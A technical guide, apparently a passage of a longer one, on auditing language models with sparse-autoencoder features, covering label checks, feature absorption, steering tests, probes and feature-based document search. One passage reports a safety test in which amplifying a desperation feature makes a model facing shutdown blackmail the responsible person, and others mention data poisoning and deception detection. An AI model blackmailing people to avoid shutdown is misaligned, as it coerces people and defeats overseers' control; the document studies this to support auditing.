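**Layer.** Templeton and colleagues looked for features in the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract concepts there. Gao and colleagues chose a point five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, late enough for many features to have formed but before the layers that focus on predicting the next token. In Llama, Liu and Deng found that early features mostly respond to particular input words and late ones mostly promote particular output words. A middle layer is the best starting point for finding concepts, and a late one for explaining outputs. If a search of one layer finds nothing, the concept may still be in another.

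**Dictionary size.** Larger dictionaries tend to have more specific features, which helps an auditor with a narrow question. They also cost more to label, and a given amount of text yields fewer examples of each feature. Paulo and colleagues compared two dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B on the same 10 million tokens. About 10% of features in the 16,000-feature dictionary fired fewer than 200 times. In the 131,000-feature dictionary, about 30% fired no more than 200 times, and 15% never fired.

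**Sample text.** Many of those silent features do fire on other text. When Paulo and colleagues used text closer to what the dictionary was trained on, the share that never fired dropped from 15% to 1%. Rare content is harder to cover. A 10-million-token sample holds only about 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, so it would almost certainly miss all 250 planted documents in the poisoning experiment. A feature that responded only to the planted phrase would then have no stored passages and no label. The auditor should therefore add text on the subject of the audit to the sample, in every relevant language.

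Features fire on tokens, but auditors usually want to find passages, so the search program has to combine a feature's token values into one score for each passage. Suppose one feature fires at strength 8 on a single token of a 100-token passage, and another fires at 0.5 on every token. Ranking by maximum puts the first feature ahead, 8 to 0.5, while ranking by average puts the second ahead, 0.5 to 0.08. The maximum is better for finding a brief mention, and the average is better for finding what a passage is about.

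Short excerpts can also mislead. Five doctoral students tried the tool that Kerrigan and colleagues built, which shows only a few tokens around each peak. Some could not tell whether the classifier had made a mistake or the article's topic label was wrong. Pasting an excerpt back into the tool can give different activations, because the missing text influenced the original ones. Storing the whole passage, with the activation strength at every token, avoids both problems and takes little extra space.

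## Checking whether a feature means what its label says

Suppose an auditor searches a feature dictionary for "deception" and finds a feature with that label. Before relying on the label, the auditor should make these checks, in this order:

| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Test the label on new text | The feature also fires on other things |
| Look for deception on which the feature is silent | The feature covers only part of the concept |
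| Change the feature and measure the output | The feature detects deception but has no effect on what the model does |
| Run the same procedure on a random network, and try simpler methods | The score says nothing about what the model learned, or a cheaper method works better |

### Testing the label on new text

Paulo and colleagues score labels with a method called detection. A language model reads the label and a set of passages, then predicts which passages make the feature fire. For each feature, the team used 100 passages on which it fires, ten from each tenth of its range of firing strengths, and 100 random passages on which it does not fire. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives about 0.5.

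| What the team scored | Median detection score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, dictionary of 262,000 features | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 9B, dictionary of 131,000 features | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B neurons, counting only the 32 most active on each token | 0.59 |
| A dictionary with random directions | 0.54 |
| Random labels | 0.51 |

Labels written by people also scored 0.74, so a better labelling model may not help much. The labels for a quarter of the Gemma features scored below 0.63, closer to a random label's score than to a perfect one. Scoring costs about $590 per 100,000 features, nearly 30 times as much as writing the labels, but an auditor who only cares about a few features can easily afford to score those.

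The choice of passages matters a great deal. Suppose that 1,000 passages in a collection of a million involve deception, and that the "deception" feature fires on 2,000 passages:

| Strength of firing | Passages | Involve deception | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 98 | 98% |
| Medium | 400 | 260 | 65% |
| Weak | 1,500 | 242 | 16% |
| All | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |

The feature's precision is 600/2,000, or 30%, and its recall is 600/1,000, or 60%. An auditor who reads only the 20 strongest passages will probably find deception in all of them and conclude that the label is right. A detection test that uses only strong passages is misleading for the same reason. A scorer that recognises deception perfectly would be right about 98 of the 100 strong passages and nearly all of the 100 silent ones, for a score of 0.99. If the 100 firing passages came from the whole range of activation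 strengths instead, the scorer would be right about only 30 of them, and the score would be (30 + 100)/200 = 0.65.

Ignoring weak firings raises precision to 358/500, or 72%, but lowers recall to 36%.

In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a label written from only the strongest passages described a feature as responding to buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, and scored 0.74. The feature also fires on "buff" and on the television series *Buffy*. A label written from the whole range of strengths included these and scored 0.93. But for a feature about leftover food, the label from the strongest passages scored 0.89 against 0.54, because the weaker passages obscured the pattern. It makes sense to write both labels and keep the one that scores higher on new text.

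Random passages on which the feature does not fire usually make the test too easy. If the feature fires only on financial fraud, the label "deception" is too broad, but testing it against recipes and football reports won't reveal that. An auditor could add harder cases, such as honest confessions, lies told to a spouse, and phrases like "deceptively simple". *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds passages on which the feature does not fire but another feature with a similar direction does. It also uses separate articles for writing and testing labels, and has two language models test each other's labels.

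Testing a feature on new sentences written from its label can also reveal that the label is too broad. In *SAGE* (2025), a language model writes the sentences from the label alone, and the score is the share of them on which the feature reaches at least half of its highest known activation. If a feature labelled "lying" responds only to fraud, most sentences about other lies will fall below that threshold.

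People can check labels too. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people each read labels for 50 features and chose which of two passages made each feature fire. Guessing would average 25 correct answers. They averaged 43.67 with labels from the best method and 31.67 with labels from a method called Activation Oracles.

All these tests check whether a feature fires, but most ignore how strongly it fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) shows that yes-or-no scoring is poor at distinguishing a correct label from one that gets the order of activation strengths backwards. Anyone who plans to rank documents by a feature's strength should therefore also test whether the label predicts which of two passages activates the feature more strongly.

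Scores for single features are also noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored features from two models using different random draws of example passages. Average scores stayed similar, but the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another only about as much as expected by chance. Lasting differences between features explained only 18% of the variation in detection scores for one model and 7% for the other. Some noise is unavoidable in a small test. If a feature's true score is 0.74, its measured score has a standard error of 0.10 with 20 passages and 0.03 with 200. An auditor who picks the best-scoring of many features should rescore it on a new draw of passages.

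### Finding the cases a feature misses

The "deception" feature above misses 400 of the 1,000 passages that involve deception, but reading random passages where it doesn't fire is a poor way to discover this. Only 400 of those 998,000 passages involve deception, so a sample of 100 has about a 4% chance of containing one. The auditor has to find or write examples of deception first, then check whether the feature fires on them.

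Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a systematic kind of miss called feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing wherever a more specific feature fires. They studied spelling, where the right answers are clear. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of words, trained a linear probe to read each letter from the model's activations, and looked for the dictionary feature most similar to each probe.

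One feature in layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), was 0.81. A precision of 95% and a recall of 71%, for example, would give this score. The feature fired on most of the S-words tested but did not fire on "short". The model could still spell "short", and a probe still detected the S, so the activations did contain information about the first letter.

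A feature for the word "short" fired instead of the S feature. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the S feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the S feature does when it fires, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the activation. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than switching off any other feature. After the team removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, switching it off had little effect.

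This happens because a dictionary is trained to use few features at once. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and the word "short" contains both at strength 1. Two separate features would have a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2. One feature pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Training favours this combined feature because its strength is lower and it never causes an error, since "short" always starts with S. In a dictionary with a fixed limit on active features, merging the two also leaves room for another feature.

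Chanin and colleagues confirmed this explanation with artificial data containing four known features. The dictionary recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only together with a more general one, the entry for the general feature failed to activate whenever the specific feature was present.

They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones. They measured its rate as

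absorption rate = words where another feature has absorbed the letter / words the probe classifies correctly.

The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. This matters for auditors, who may choose a large dictionary because its features are more specific. The measure probably understates the problem, because it counts a word only if the general feature does not activate at all and a single other feature dominates.

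A "deception" feature could likewise be silent on phishing emails because "phishing" has a feature of its own. To look for such gaps, an auditor can:

1. Collect examples of many kinds of deception, along with similar honest text.
2. Train a linear probe on some of them, and list the other examples that the probe catches and the feature misses.
3. Find which features fire on those examples and have directions similar to the probe's.
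4. Add these features to the original one, and measure the precision and recall of the whole group on new examples.

The same steps help when a concept has split into several features. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. Neither is misleading, but an auditor needs both to detect words that start with the letter in either form.

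### Changing the feature and measuring the output

A feature can detect deception with high precision and recall and still have no influence on whether the model deceives anyone. To test for influence, the auditor changes the feature's strength while the model runs:

new activation = old activation + (new strength − old strength) × feature direction.

If the feature fires at 3, subtracting three times its direction from the original activation switches it off, and adding the same amount doubles it. It is important to edit the original activation because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues explain, replacing it with the dictionary's rebuilt version also removes everything the dictionary failed to capture, which can change the output by itself.

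*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes two features that look alike but behave differently. Both respond to the word "green", and both fired when the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. The passages that activated them most strongly were similar, as were the output words they promoted. Suppressing the first feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the second did not change it. The second feature feeds into later features for colour codes in programming. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing that feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

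They then tested whether a language model could use descriptions to tell such features apart. Each of ten groups contained three to five similar features, only one of which affected the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to affect the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the top passages. When it also saw the top output words and the later features that each feature feeds into, its score improved to 0.355. These preliminary results suggest that the information on a typical feature page is almost useless for predicting which features affect the answer.

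The same problem came up in a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 plays an assistant that learns it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. The model normally refuses to use the affair for blackmail. Researchers amplified several features related to desperation, but only one made the model commit blackmail. The others fed into features about discussing desperation rather than acting on it.

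Even if switching a feature off has no effect, the model may still use it, because another route through the network can carry the same information. Switching off several related features together can help test this.

A large effect on the output can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a direction made of two parts. One part tracks a concept but has no connection to the output, and the other can change the output but is normally inactive. Copying a value along this direction from one input to another changes the answer through a route the model wasn't using, so the edit doesn't show how the model normally produces its answer.

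Any strong enough edit to a feature will change the output somehow. A good experiment keeps the feature at strengths that occur naturally, makes equally large edits to unrelated features for comparison, and checks whether the model's other abilities suffer. If amplifying a "deception" feature makes the model lie, but amplifying a random feature by the same amount does too, the result is little evidence that the feature represents deception.

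### Comparing with a random network

A high label score is easier to get than it seems. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They labelled and scored 100 features from each dictionary. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, but differed more clearly for small models.

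Random networks can produce features with accurate labels because a word has the same embedding each time it occurs. The word "short" remains recognisable even after passing through layers of random weights, so a feature that fires on it will score well with the label "the word 'short'". When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random embedding, scores fell nearly to chance.

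The random dictionary in the earlier table, which scored 0.54, is a much weaker control. It shows that training the dictionary matters, but it doesn't test whether the labels reflect anything the language model learned.

Heap and colleagues found that in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random models, they mostly stayed tied to one or a few. An auditor can therefore check whether the "deception" feature fires on "lied", "forged" and "pretended", and on a deceptive message that contains no such word. If it fires only on the word "deception", a high label score is not evidence that the model has learned the concept.

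Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has found the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, on artificial data with known features, three of four leading dictionary designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

### Comparing with probes and prompts

An auditor who has labelled examples of deception doesn't need a dictionary to look for it, because a linear probe can learn a direction from the examples. An even simpler method, difference-in-means, uses

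direction = average activation on deceptive text − average activation on honest text.

Several studies in 2025 compared dictionaries with such methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They used validation data to choose the best method for each task twice, first from five standard kinds of probe and then from a larger set that added probes on dictionary features. Dictionary probes were chosen for 14 tasks, but average performance on the final test was slightly lower with the larger set.

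Kantamneni and colleagues expected dictionaries to do better in difficult conditions, but found no advantage on average with tiny training sets, rare categories or wrong labels. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, dictionary probes often did worse than ordinary ones. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the same team, says that promising results for dictionaries repeatedly disappeared once the team found a strong baseline.

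At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues studied a task closer to an audit, detecting harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, which included new ways of disguising harmful requests and new harmless requests that looked harmful. An ordinary linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 on the new data. No single dictionary feature could fit the training data well. Groups of about 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

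Part of the problem was that the dictionary had discarded some relevant information. On the new data, a linear probe on the rebuilt activations had an AUC 0.048 lower than one on the original activations. The team lowered the priority of dictionary research. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommended starting with simple methods such as prompting and probing, and turning to complex ones only when those fail.

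*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to make two Gemma 2 models include particular concepts in their answers, with 500 concepts per task. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them made the overall score 0. Prompting, the simplest method, did best, followed by fine-tuning, and dictionary features were not competitive. Dictionary features were also not competitive at detecting concepts, for which difference-in-means was among the best methods.

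Poor labels may explain some of this. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose and label the dictionary features, and came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. The result favours dictionaries, but relying on labelled data gives up their main practical advantage, which is that they don't need it.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to drawing broad conclusions from the DeepMind experiment. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not beat an ordinary probe, because classifiers that rely on a few clear concepts don't necessarily work better on new data. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that harmful intent is the kind of thing a useful dictionary should capture. But he agreed that dictionaries are promising for finding things that nobody thought to label.

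A probe can find only what its examples were chosen to show, but a dictionary of features can reveal problems in the examples themselves, as it did in DeepMind's own experiment. Among the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests, the team found one for question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team fixed the data before training its final probes, so the dictionary contributed to the probes' success.

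But discoveries made with dictionaries also need to be compared with what baseline methods find. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws by reading the text that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. Marks himself notes that searching the training data by meaning worked well in an auditing game where dictionaries had seemed impressive.

Marks sees more value in using feature labels when an auditor knows that a classifier relies on an unwanted cue, such as gender, but has no data that separates the cue from the real task. The auditor can read the labels and remove the features for gender. This works only if the labels are right and the features cover all of the cue. In Marks's main example, simply deleting gendered words also worked well.

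The auditor with the "deception" feature does best to treat it as a lead. If it points to a kind of deception that nobody had considered, the auditor can collect examples, train a probe on them, and use the probe for detection from then on.

### Reading someone else's feature finding

Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label supported only by selected examples as weak evidence. They rate it as moderate if it predicts firing on unseen text, and stronger if it also distinguishes the feature from similar ones. A reader can ask these questions about any published finding:

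1. Did the researchers test the label on new passages, including weak firings and difficult silent cases?
2. How many features did they examine before choosing this one, and did its score hold up on a fresh draw?
3. What share of the concept does the feature miss, and how did they find the missed cases?
4. If they say that the feature causes a behaviour, did they change it, and did equal changes to other features have less effect?
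5. Would the same procedure give a similar score on a network with random weights?
6. How well does a linear probe do with the same labelled examples, or a prompt with none?

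## Searching documents by the features they activate

A word index lists the documents that contain each word. An index can list features in the same way, so that looking up a feature for legal disclaimers returns the documents that activate it, however the disclaimers are worded. Building and searching one takes four steps:

1. Run each document through a language model, called the reader, and use a sparse autoencoder to find the features that fire on each token.
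2. Pool the token values into one value per feature for the whole document, usually the maximum or the sum.
3. For each feature, store the documents on which it fires and how strongly.
4. Turn the query into features, either by running it through the same reader or by matching it to the features' labels, and rank the documents.

The model that reads the documents can be different from the model under audit, because its features are used here to describe text. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) uses a single reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, to study the outputs of many other models.

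Running the reader takes most of the computation. A single processor would need about 60 years to run a reader with 70 billion weights over a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, by the same calculation as for similarity search. A large reader is therefore practical only for samples, and indexing a whole corpus requires a small one.

### Latent Terms

In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) used small existing models built for similarity search. These models compute an activation for each token, and most combine the activations into one embedding per document. The team kept the token activations and trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct them, using educational web pages and no examples of queries or relevant documents. The autoencoder has 32,768 features, 16 of which are active on each token.

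For each document, the program adds up a feature's strengths over all tokens and takes the square root. The result, w, replaces the word count in BM25, the standard keyword-ranking formula, so each feature that the query and document share contributes

w(query) × log(N / n) × w(document) × (k + 1) / (k × (1 − b + b × L) + w(document)),

where n is now the number of documents on which the feature fires. Suppose a feature fires at strengths 4, 3 and 2 in a document of average length. The sum is 9 and w is 3. With the paper's default of k = 8, the last part of the formula comes to 3 × 9 / (8 + 3) ≈ 2.5. If the feature had fired only once, at 4, it would come to 1.8.

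BM25 gives rare terms more weight, which helps only if some terms are much rarer than others. Words meet this condition because, by Zipf's law, the r-th most common word occurs roughly 1/r times as often as the most common one. The features roughly follow this pattern, although more of them fire almost everywhere and the frequencies of the rest fall less steeply. One likely reason is that about a third of the features respond to particular words, such as "bridge", so how often they fire depends on how common those words are. The autoencoder also limits how many features fire on each token, but not how often any one feature fires across the corpus. By contrast, SPLADE, a method that learns word weights for searching, has a training penalty that discourages very common terms, and BM25 works badly on its output.

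The table compares the methods on BEIR, a set of 15 search tests, and on LIMIT, the test about what invented people like. The BEIR score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

| Model | BEIR, usual scoring | BEIR, Latent Terms | LIMIT recall in top 100, usual scoring | LIMIT recall in top 100, Latent Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever (one embedding per document) | 0.415 | 0.474 | 5% | 73% |
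| Nomic (one embedding per document) | 0.521 | 0.526 | – | – |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one embedding per token) | 0.547 | 0.500 | 87% | 89% |
| Keyword search with BM25 | 0.419 | – | 96% | – |

Contriever's jump on LIMIT is good evidence that its token activations hold details that a single embedding loses. Nomic's small gain on BEIR is not a real advantage, because the team tuned BM25's constants for each dataset. Without tuning, Latent Terms averaged 0.527 on 14 of the datasets, compared with 0.530 for Nomic's own embeddings. The features also depend on the reader's training for search. With BERT, a language model without that training, the BEIR score was only 0.245.

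Keyword search was the best method on LIMIT and on one BEIR dataset about controversial questions. On the BEIR dataset, it scored 0.667, while no version of Latent Terms scored above 0.405.

### Pooling before or after the dictionary

Clavié and colleagues found that summing a feature's strengths across tokens worked slightly better than taking the maximum. Both methods pool only after the dictionary has processed each token separately, so a property of the whole passage may already be lost.

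Suppose every token's activation in a 100-token passage contains a direction for "French" at strength 1 and a direction for its own word at strength 3. A dictionary limited to one feature per token will represent the word every time, so "French" never appears in the index. Averaging the 100 activations first keeps "French" at strength 1 but reduces a word that occurs once to 0.03. A dictionary trained on such averages will represent "French" instead of the word.

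*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) applied this idea to chat transcripts, averaging over each turn (one message from the user or the assistant). According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations without averaging. A turn-averaged dictionary gives about 128 per turn, however long the turn is. It has to be trained separately, because an ordinary dictionary reconstructs the averages with more than three times the error.

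In one example, an assistant says that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, but the correct answer is 88. The token-level dictionary produced features for digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged one produced a feature labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The researchers chose this example by hand, and the feature might respond to digit puzzles, which small models often get wrong, rather than to incorrect answers. Running the same turn with the answer 88 would help distinguish between the two.

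In larger tests, a language model read only the feature labels. It picked the matching turn out of ten 95% of the time with token-level features pooled by maximum, and 74% of the time with turn-averaged features. When asked which list described a turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged list 80% of the time. Averaging keeps the general character of a text but loses the details that distinguish it from similar texts.

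In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on passages of 32 to 512 tokens. One version, Mean-Chunk, rebuilds a passage's average activation. Another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average activation of a neighbouring passage from the same document, which favours information the two passages share.

To test retrieval, the team paired passages from the same document that shared at most 10% of their distinct words, then used one to search for the other. Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level dictionary. In one pair, both passages were about volcanic activity but shared no content words. Cross-Chunk was trained to predict one passage from its neighbour, so this test suits it unusually well.

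Mean-Chunk gave a more surprising result for backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another. The team looked for features that detect it, then rewrote the test passages without cue words such as "wait". Mean-Chunk's feature still detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the features from the two token-level dictionaries detected under 5%.

### A query for each kind of index

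Suppose an auditor wants to find chatbot answers that got stuck repeating themselves. There is no useful word to look up in a word index, because these answers can contain any words. Searching for "repetitive" or "loop" would find answers about repetition instead.

Jiang and colleagues ran this query on 10,000 chatbot answers. Their program compared the query with the labels of the reader's features and found several close matches, including "Model is stuck in a repetitive output loop". It then ranked the answers by how strongly they activated those features. The top results included a French passage that repeated "de la peur" and a recipe that listed the same tomatoes and onions over and over. OpenAI's embeddings, given only the query, returned text about models and memory instead. The feature search had an average precision of 0.53, where 1 means all the relevant answers rank first. Embedding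 search scored 0.13, even with example phrases written by a language model. A program that counts repeated phrases would also find many of these answers, but the auditor would have to think of writing it.

Suppose the auditor wants every page that mentions Gerlaw, the city from the section on attribution. A word index has an entry for "gerlaw" and returns exactly those pages. A dictionary of 32,768 features almost certainly has no feature for the name, so the query would activate features for things like surnames and small towns. If those features fire together on one passage in 10,000, about 36,500 passages in a corpus of 365 million would match roughly as well as the right ones, and averaging would make this worse.

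A feature search can also fail on common subjects. When Jiang and colleagues searched a sample of the Pile for programming questions, average precision was 0.76 with embeddings and 0.20 with features. The best-matching feature label was "The user is asking for mathematical or programming explanations", which probably describes chat requests better than web forums. For sexually explicit text, the figures were 0.44 and 0.06. This may be partly because Goodfire, which made the feature dictionary, removed many harmful features before releasing it. An auditor looking for harmful content should ask about such removals first.

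Average precision across the six test collections was 0.42 for embeddings with example phrases, 0.44 for features and 0.49 for the two rankings combined. Combining the methods is the sensible default, with a word index added for names.

### Comparing two sets of documents

All these searches start from a query. Features can also show how two sets of documents differ when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Jiang and colleagues use this procedure:

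1. For each feature, calculate the share of documents in each set on which it fires.
2. Subtract one share from the other and keep the 200 largest differences, ignoring any below 3 percentage points.
3. Write new labels for these features, using documents from the two sets.
4. Have a language model merge the labels into at most ten hypotheses.
5. Have a language model check every document for each hypothesised property, and compare the shares again.

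The auditor should hold back some documents for step 5. Suppose a feature fires on 10% of the documents in each of two unrelated sets of 1,000. The difference between the measured shares has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013,

so a feature with no real difference will exceed 3 points about once in 40 times. Among 5,000 such features, about 125 would pass by chance.

The team compared answers from Grok-4 and nine other leading models to the same 1,000 prompts. Grok-4 offered further help most often, 46 points above the next model, and more often asked for context to clarify what the user meant. One of the two baselines also found the difference in offers of help. In that baseline, a language model read the answers directly and listed differences, which the program then grouped.

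The table shows how many tokens each approach processed to produce its hypotheses.

| Comparison | Features | Language model reading the texts (two versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, each against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 and 27.5 million |
| A fine-tuned model against its original | 0.7 million | 1.7 and 1.3 million |
| One model with and without a system prompt | 7.4 million | 15.4 and 13.3 million |

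Features save the most when there are many comparisons, because the reader processes each text only once. With only two sets, the saving is roughly a factor of two, and the hypotheses drawn from features covered no more of the differences than the language model's did. On film descriptions with known genres, asking GPT-5 for the main difference scored 0.90, compared with 0.75 for features.

The same index can reveal features that occur together unexpectedly. The measure is

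log(share with both / (share with A × share with B)) / −log(share with both),

which is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always occur together. If A fires on 10% of documents, B on 2% and both on 1.5%, the score is 0.48. The program then drops pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet".

Jiang and colleagues applied this method to 10,000 examples from the data used to train Tulu 3, an open assistant. Features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the answers, because many answers to mathematics problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". A language model that read the data had missed this pattern. The team then tested Tulu 3 on new prompts and found that it had learned to write the sentence. It did so most often for problems with several parts and a named character, and also for some programming questions.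 An auditor who knows the sentence can use an exact-string search to count how often it appears in the full dataset.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares how well two models predict the same text. It joins each word's contextual embedding to the probabilities that the two models gave the word, and trains a dictionary of 3,000 features on the results. It keeps the features whose top words show a clear difference in probability between the models, and a language model labels them.

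Tjuatja and Neubig ran this comparison on about 80 million words. Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B predicted the text almost equally well overall, yet comparing models from these two families produced the most distinct features. For example, OLMo was better at predicting semicolons and commas, and Llama was better at predicting quotation marks and tabs. To test whether such differences also appear in what the models write, the researchers made eight predictions about which of the 13-billion-weight versions would produce a given string more often. Six were statistically significant. Most of the differences are about formatting and style, so an auditor may have to read many labels to find one that matters.

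Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that dictionaries are best at discovery. In the studies where probes and prompts beat dictionaries, the researchers named the concept in advance. Dictionaries have done better when the researchers had to find the concept, as in a study of what makes people click on headlines. In that study, features produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting, topic models or word sequences. The same five researchers carried out the study, but the results from Jiang and colleagues also support their argument.

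Their best argument is that an unreliable feature does less harm in discovery than in detection. Once an auditor has found a concept through a feature, they can label the documents for it directly and stop using the feature. Labeling catches false leads, but it cannot recover a concept that no feature suggested. When Jiang and colleagues planted emoji-filled Croatian texts in a collection, a dictionary of 16,000 features failed to reveal the pattern, probably because none of its labels mentioned Croatian.

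## What a finite list of features leaves out

Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but when Templeton and colleagues searched their largest dictionary, which has 34 million features, they found features for only about 60% of them. An auditor who relied on that search would have wrongly concluded that the model had no information about the rest.

The dictionary may have missed features that the model stores as separate directions, in which case a better dictionary would find them. Or the model may hold some of its knowledge as overlapping patterns that don't divide into entries, in which case no list would be complete. Dictionaries lose information in several ways, and the right response to a search that finds nothing depends on which one caused the failure.

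### Three features in two dimensions

The superposition hypothesis holds that models fit in extra features by letting their directions overlap. The simplest case has three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87).

Any two of them have a dot product of −0.5. As in a sparse autoencoder, a feature's reading is the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, or zero if that product is negative.

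| Active features | Activation | Reading for a | Reading for b | Reading for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a and b | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| a, b and c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one of the three features is active, it is read at full strength. If two are active, each is read at half strength, and if all three are active, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together. If each feature is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, an active feature is alone about 98% of the time (0.99²). Packing in more features can also make a combination of features look like a different one. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes two neurons that represent five concepts, so that "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple".

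Large models have much more room. Two random directions in n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n, which is 0.016 for a layer of 4,000 neurons. The chance that they overlap by more than ε is at most 2e^(−nε²/2). Since m directions form about m²/2 pairs, the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than ε is at most

m² × e^(−nε²/2),

which stays below 1 as long as m is less than e^(nε²/4). With 4,000 neurons, there is room for at least 22,000 directions that overlap by no more than 0.1, and for nearly 6 billion if the limit is 0.15.

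The number of features active at once matters more. If 100 other features are active at strength 1, their small overlaps add up to a typical error of √100 × 0.016 = 0.16 in each reading. With 4,000 active, the error would be as large as the feature itself.

A neuron can respond to several unrelated things without superposition. In the first section's example, "bridge" and "French" each used both neurons, even though two neurons have room for two perpendicular directions.

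### What reconstruction misses

The most direct evidence of loss is the part of the activation that a dictionary fails to rebuild. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of dictionary, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of the small language model GPT-2. The dictionaries left 10% to 17% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Allowing more active features per token helped a little. In one design, going from 32 to 80 reduced the unexplained variance from 14% to 10%.

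Explained variance is an average over all tokens, so rare content barely affects it. Suppose a concept appears on one token in 10,000 and supplies 1% of the variance on those tokens. It then accounts for about a millionth of the total variance, and a dictionary could omit it entirely with no visible change in its score.

Artificial data show how strongly this affects rare features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, cited in the section on checking labels, planted 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Their frequencies ranged from about 3 samples per million to 6 per hundred. Three of the four designs recovered 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. A design that recovered exactly the most common 8% would miss every feature that occurs in fewer than about 3% of samples. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%, which by the same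 reasoning would put its cutoff at about one sample in 1,100. Real layers have many more dimensions, so these cutoffs don't carry over directly, but an auditor should still expect a feature list to miss some rare features.

To check whether a dictionary has dropped a concept, the auditor can subtract the dictionary's reconstruction of each activation from the original and train a probe on the difference. If the probe detects the concept in new examples, at least some of the information about it is in the part the dictionary left out.

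### Why no dictionary size is the right one

A larger dictionary contains features that a smaller one lacks, but it also splits features the smaller one already had. Templeton and colleagues' dictionary of 1 million features had one for San Francisco. The corresponding part of their 4-million-feature dictionary had two, and that of their 34-million-feature dictionary had eleven. The larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart nearby in the smallest.

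A simple calculation shows why features split. Suppose two related concepts have directions with a cosine of 0.8. A single entry halfway between them has a cosine of

√((1 + 0.8) / 2) ≈ 0.95

with each, so it can rebuild 90% of the squared length of either one. A second entry would recover the remaining 10%, but training will add it only if no other use of that entry would reduce the error more. Whether the two concepts get separate features therefore depends on the size of the dictionary and on how often the training text mentions them, as well as on the model.

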